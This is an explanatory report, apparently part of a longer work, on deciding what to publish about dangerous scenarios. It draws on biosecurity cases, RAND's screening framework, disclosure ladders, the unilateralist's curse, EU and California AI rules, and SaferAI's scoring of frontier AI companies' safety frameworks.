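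Simonson and Alberts both weighed how much the milk paper would help each side and reached opposite conclusions, so the advice to weigh this doesn't settle a dispute by itself. It would have helped to judge each part of the paper separately. Knowing that a cheap remedy existed was useful to voters and almost useless to terrorists, while the reverse was probably true of some of the figures.

Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty about a hazard should usually make people more careful, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating it. This reasoning fits the decision to stop after generating the toxic molecules, but is less helpful for mirror bacteria, where either speaking or staying silent could have contributed to a catastrophe.

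One recommendation is to disclose dangerous findings in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. The Paraphrase Project followed this most closely, by repairing the software first and then restricting the most hazardous material. The mirror-bacteria researchers followed it too, although they published their analysis openly. If attackers depend on the work of well-meaning scientists, persuading those scientists to stop can hurt the attackers more than secrecy would. The recommendation is useful because it allows for both approaches, but applying it requires knowing who the attackers are and what they lack.

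Withholding information can also delay the correction of a mistake. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said existing antitoxins didn't neutralise it. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases, which limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. Other laboratories later received samples and found that existing antitoxins did work. If the original researchers had given the sequence to a few trusted laboratories, people might have learned sooner that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

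All four cases became known because the researchers published something, so the cases can't show how often silence is the better choice. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of scientists who got a surprising and potentially hazardous result and destroyed their virus stocks without telling anyone. Any evidence that this was the right decision was lost when they destroyed the stocks.

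## Rules for screening and sharing scenarios, and how they are used

The researchers in these four cases mostly had to work out for themselves what to publish. An organiser can now adopt a written procedure before asking anyone for a scenario. The most detailed procedures are for people running research projects, so an organiser will need to adapt them somewhat.

### RAND's framework

In October 2025 RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats and emerging technologies, published a framework for its own biosecurity projects. Atanda and colleagues drew the framework's questions from published work and RAND specialists, then tested them in a tabletop exercise and on real projects.

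1. **Before the project.** The lead researcher answers up to ten questions and submits them with the proposal. The opening question asks whether the work could reveal a new type of information hazard, create a new example of a known type or make an existing hazard worse. Anyone who answers "yes" or "maybe" then describes the information, who could misuse it, how bad the harm might be and how to reduce the risk. The form also asks about benefits, including those unrelated to security. It usually takes less than 30 minutes.
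2. **During the project.** Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than halfway through, the team answers another 16 questions, which takes about an hour. They rate how likely various risks are and consider whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to the culprit. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer to some of these.
3. **After the project.** Before publishing, the team completes both forms again. Managers compare the answers with the earlier ones to catch hazards that nobody expected.

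Managers decide what happens at each stage. If a hazard is new, severe or hard to judge, they can convene a board of inside and outside experts. RAND calls the board an "independent review entity", but its independence is limited, since managers choose when to consult it and can overrule it.

An organiser could not do all this for every entry. At an hour and a half each, 300 entries would take 450 hours, or more than 11 working weeks, even without the final repeat. It would be more practical to complete the first form once, for the brief, and then ask only its opening question about each entry. Screeners would need the longer form only for entries that got a "yes" or "maybe".

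To save time in another way, NTI (2026) guidance for research funders recommends a security review only for proposals that scientific reviewers have already judged highly valuable, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders*. Scenarios should instead get a quick hazard check before anyone judges their plausibility. Otherwise, everyone who judged plausibility would have read the most dangerous entries before anyone restricted them.

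### Scoring a submission

RAND's framework rates likelihood from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly") and impact from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). Suppose a submission receives these ratings:

| | Ratings on four questions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood** | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 |
| **Impact** | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 |

The framework converts the averages into "anchored" scores, which determine the submission's place in a five-by-five matrix. If the anchored scores are also 3 and 2, the submission is in the intermediate group. For this group, RAND advises going ahead with the research but publishing the results without hazardous parts such as the method or sensitive data.

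Of the other three groups, low-risk work needs no restrictions. Researchers should share high-risk results only with people who need to know them, and should not do critical-risk research at all. If somebody has already written a critical-risk scenario, the organiser can still decide not to test it or add detail to it.

Averaging can hide a serious problem. Impact ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 5 also average 2, so a screener should look at the highest rating as well as the average.

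The matrix is least reliable for the kind of event these organisers ask about. RAND took its likelihood scale from a US intelligence directive and merged the directive's two lowest ranges into one that runs up to 20 per cent, so nearly every catastrophe scenario would score 1 for likelihood. For a disaster that would kill a million people, a 0.01 per cent chance means 100 expected deaths and a 1 per cent chance means 10,000, but both would score 1 for likelihood.

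Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that very unlikely but severe threats can end up in the intermediate group, and suggest calculating the expected harm directly in such cases. These cases are typical for someone collecting catastrophe scenarios, so the calculation should be routine, even though the probabilities will be rough.

### A disclosure ladder

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure, from L0 to L3, for research on AI safety. They overlap with RAND's categories:

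| What happens to the material | RAND's risk group | Navaie's level |
|---|---|---|
| **Published in full** | Low | L0 |
| **Published without the hazardous parts** | Intermediate | L1 |
| **Shared only with selected people** | High | L2 |
| **Released later, with the reason for the delay published now** | – | L3 |
| **Research not done** | Critical | – |

The bigger difference is who must justify the decision. RAND's researchers describe the hazards, and their managers decide how to handle them. Under Navaie's proposal, anyone who wants to withhold material needs approval from a committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside specialist. The committee must record who could misuse the material, how much harm is likely, whether removing details or limiting access would help, which level applies, and when to reconsider. If any of these is missing, the committee should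 not approve the restriction. Its members sign a public log, and critics can appeal to a second committee with at least half new members.

These rules suit research on whether an AI system is safe, because a company may be tempted to withhold an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous. They suit dangerous scenarios less well, because the public log names the categories of withheld material, and an entry such as "attack on a water supply" would show attackers where to look. An organiser could instead report only that it had withheld, for example, 12 of 300 entries and would review them in two years.

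### How many people should read an entry

In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, such as publishing an idea. If publication would be a mistake, it takes only one person's misjudgement for the mistake to happen. If *n* people know the idea and each independently has a probability *p* of wrongly publishing it, then

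chance that someone publishes = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 5 per cent chance per person, the risk grows quickly:

| People who know the idea | Chance that someone wrongly publishes it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 25 | 72% |

Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) make the same point in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*: even if twenty-four people think of a hazardous idea and keep quiet, a twenty-fifth can spread it irreversibly.

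Dividing raw submissions among screeners, instead of sending them all to everyone, reduces the chance that a hazardous one gets out. Suppose there are five hazardous entries and ten screeners, and each screener has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly releasing any hazardous entry they read. If everyone reads everything, there are 50 chances for a wrong decision, and the probability that at least one entry gets out is 92 per cent. If each entry has only two readers, there are ten chances and the probability is 40 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and the calculation assumes independent judgements, whereas real screeners share training and can talk to one another. Talking helps, and Bostrom and his co-authors recommended that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement before acting alone.

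The contributor also knows the idea and may have told friends about it before sending it in. An organiser should therefore tell contributors at the start whom to consult if they think an idea is dangerous.

Bakerlee and Alexanian go further and tell people taking an introductory biosecurity course not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm with biology at all. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5 per cent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over 30 years and that will become widely known in ten years anyway. If it becomes known today, people are exposed to the danger for 30 years instead of 20, which raises the risk from that design by half. They put the increase in total risk at 2.5 percentage points, but it should be 2.5 per cent of the original total. A total risk of 10 per cent would therefore rise to 10.25 per cent, which is still a large increase for one conversation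 to cause.

They also suggest making these discussions safer by specifying how bad a disease is without speculating about its biology. People can then discuss hospitals, masks and vaccines without designing anything. An organiser could do the same for other dangerous subjects, as in the power-cut brief.

### The cost of too few readers

Restricting access also makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose each reader has a 70 per cent chance of noticing that a scenario could not work. Two independent readers would both miss the flaw 9 per cent of the time, while ten would almost never all miss it. If the flaw is missed, defenders could spend money on an impossible threat, and outsiders would have no way to correct them. Secrecy over the botulinum toxin delayed such a correction.

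Navaie argues that hidden evidence is itself a hazard in safety-critical work, because errors can go unnoticed. In a pilot check of ten papers on AI alignment, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with so few of them, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. The result suggests that outside checks are uncommon even when nobody has declared the work hazardous.

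An organiser can reduce the conflict by giving reviewers separate steps, as in testing, and by not letting the people who read an entry vote on releasing a summary of it.

The voting rule matters because reviewers can be too cautious as well as too careless. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience told a National Academies workshop that reviewers' opinions varied widely on a report his company wrote with Microsoft. He noted that the most cautious reviewers can have too much influence, because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. If each of ten reviewers has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting and any one of them can block publication, the chance of a wrong refusal is again 40 per cent. If three such reviewers vote independently and the majority decides, the chance is less than 1 per cent.

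Journals seem to refuse papers less often than this might suggest. After a dispute over bird flu research, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to examine potentially dangerous papers. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told the National Academies workshop that the committee had asked authors for changes but had never rejected a paper on safety or security grounds. This could mean that small changes are usually enough, or that reviewers are reluctant to say no.

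Formal rules can also miss most of the work they are meant to cover. According to Atanda and colleagues, the US government's biosecurity advisers acknowledged that earlier policies on dangerous research had captured only a small fraction of relevant projects. The review process also applied only to federally funded research, so it probably would not have covered a privately organised scenario contest.

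### What AI companies are required to do

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

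Companies that sign the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) must have a structured process for identifying systemic risks. They must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, they then write scenarios and model how the harm could come about. The chapter allows a method less advanced than the state of the art only if that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

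Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts don't agree on a definition. A regulator can easily check whether a company has written scenarios, but will find it harder to judge whether they are good enough.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as one. The law therefore makes a company's promises partly enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to keep them vague.

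### What the companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies as they stood in late 2025. The researchers used 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and OpenAI scored 33. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54 per cent, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

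| | Result |
|---|---|
| **Identifying risks overall** | Median of 16%; OpenAI highest with 32% |
| **Looking for previously unknown risks** | 0% for nine companies; no more than 10% for the others |
| **Modelling how harm could occur** | Meta 41%, xAI 31%, others 4–29% |
| **Using red-team findings to improve risk models** | No company above 10% |

The companies promise least about discovering risks that nobody has listed, which is the purpose of solicitation. Amazon and G42, an Emirati company, indicated only that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". The expert workshops promised in one framework are a rare exception. Meta was the only company to promise either to look for new risks after releasing a model or to add them to its risk models.

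In December 2023, as its Preparedness Challenge was ending, OpenAI published a trial version of its framework that included a search for "unknown unknowns". The company described a "dedicated workstream" for adding new kinds of risk and admitted that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The later version that SaferAI scored has no such commitment, and instead sets conditions that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it closely, including being plausible, measurable and severe. These conditions help a company decide which known risks deserve attention, but a new risk may be hard to measure because nobody has studied it. SaferAI still gave OpenAI the highest score for identifying risks, partly because the company divides the dangers of autonomous AI into several categories.

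A framework can score lower than another without being less safe. xAI did well on risk modelling partly because it published five concrete steps in a scenario about biological and chemical weapons, which SaferAI's researchers called the leading practice in the industry. A company that showed such steps only to vetted experts might have scored lower for being careful. Future scoring could give credit for a confidential model if an independent reviewer confirmed that it existed and was sound.

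The researchers also judged only the text of the frameworks, so a company that scored zero may still look for unknown risks. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper. In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its framework, replacing the one they scored. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework.

### What companies have done

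There is much less public evidence of what companies do than of what they promise. OpenAI searched widely for new misuse scenarios through its 2023 challenge, but it did not say which entries changed its plans.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes how xAI broke a promise to share evaluation results when it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on the model's capabilities and risks. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 also committed the company to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but by August the framework said only that xAI "may" let vetted red teams see unredacted versions of its publications. Anthropic's 2026 framework dropped the company's commitments to pause development unilaterally, but Anthropic explained its reasons at length. Such explanations help outsiders judge whether a company has learned something or just lowered its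 standards.

### Sharing scenarios between companies and governments

Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop of 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants favoured tiered disclosure, with general findings shared widely and detailed scenarios and numbers available only to trusted technical bodies. Some thought the structure of a risk model would often be more useful to others, and less sensitive, than its exact probabilities. For a power cut, that would mean telling every region that fuel deliveries and water pumps depend on each other, but keeping one region's list of vulnerable pumping stations private.

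Participants also said that a company might face a lawsuit or bad publicity if it disclosed a scenario before it had a defence, so they suggested legal protection for people who report risks in good faith. They wanted a trusted body outside government and industry to collect reports, and mentioned the system NASA runs for aviation, which was set up because companies were reluctant to share information directly with regulators. They also thought an organisation that helps a developer build its risk model should not later audit it.

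They also warned that a risk estimate based on a limited set of scenarios is likely to be too low. Such an estimate may still be good enough to compare defences, but it is a poor basis for declaring an AI system safe.

These are informed opinions, and the workshop did not test whether tiered disclosure prevents misuse or leads to better defences. They are also not entirely independent of SaferAI's scoring, because two people who co-wrote the workshop report also worked on that study. Companies and governments could start producing better evidence by publishing anonymised summaries of disclosure decisions or overall totals, as RAND suggests. If they also recorded how many scenarios they had shared with defenders and what the defenders changed as a result, outsiders could begin to judge whether the restrictions were worthwhile.
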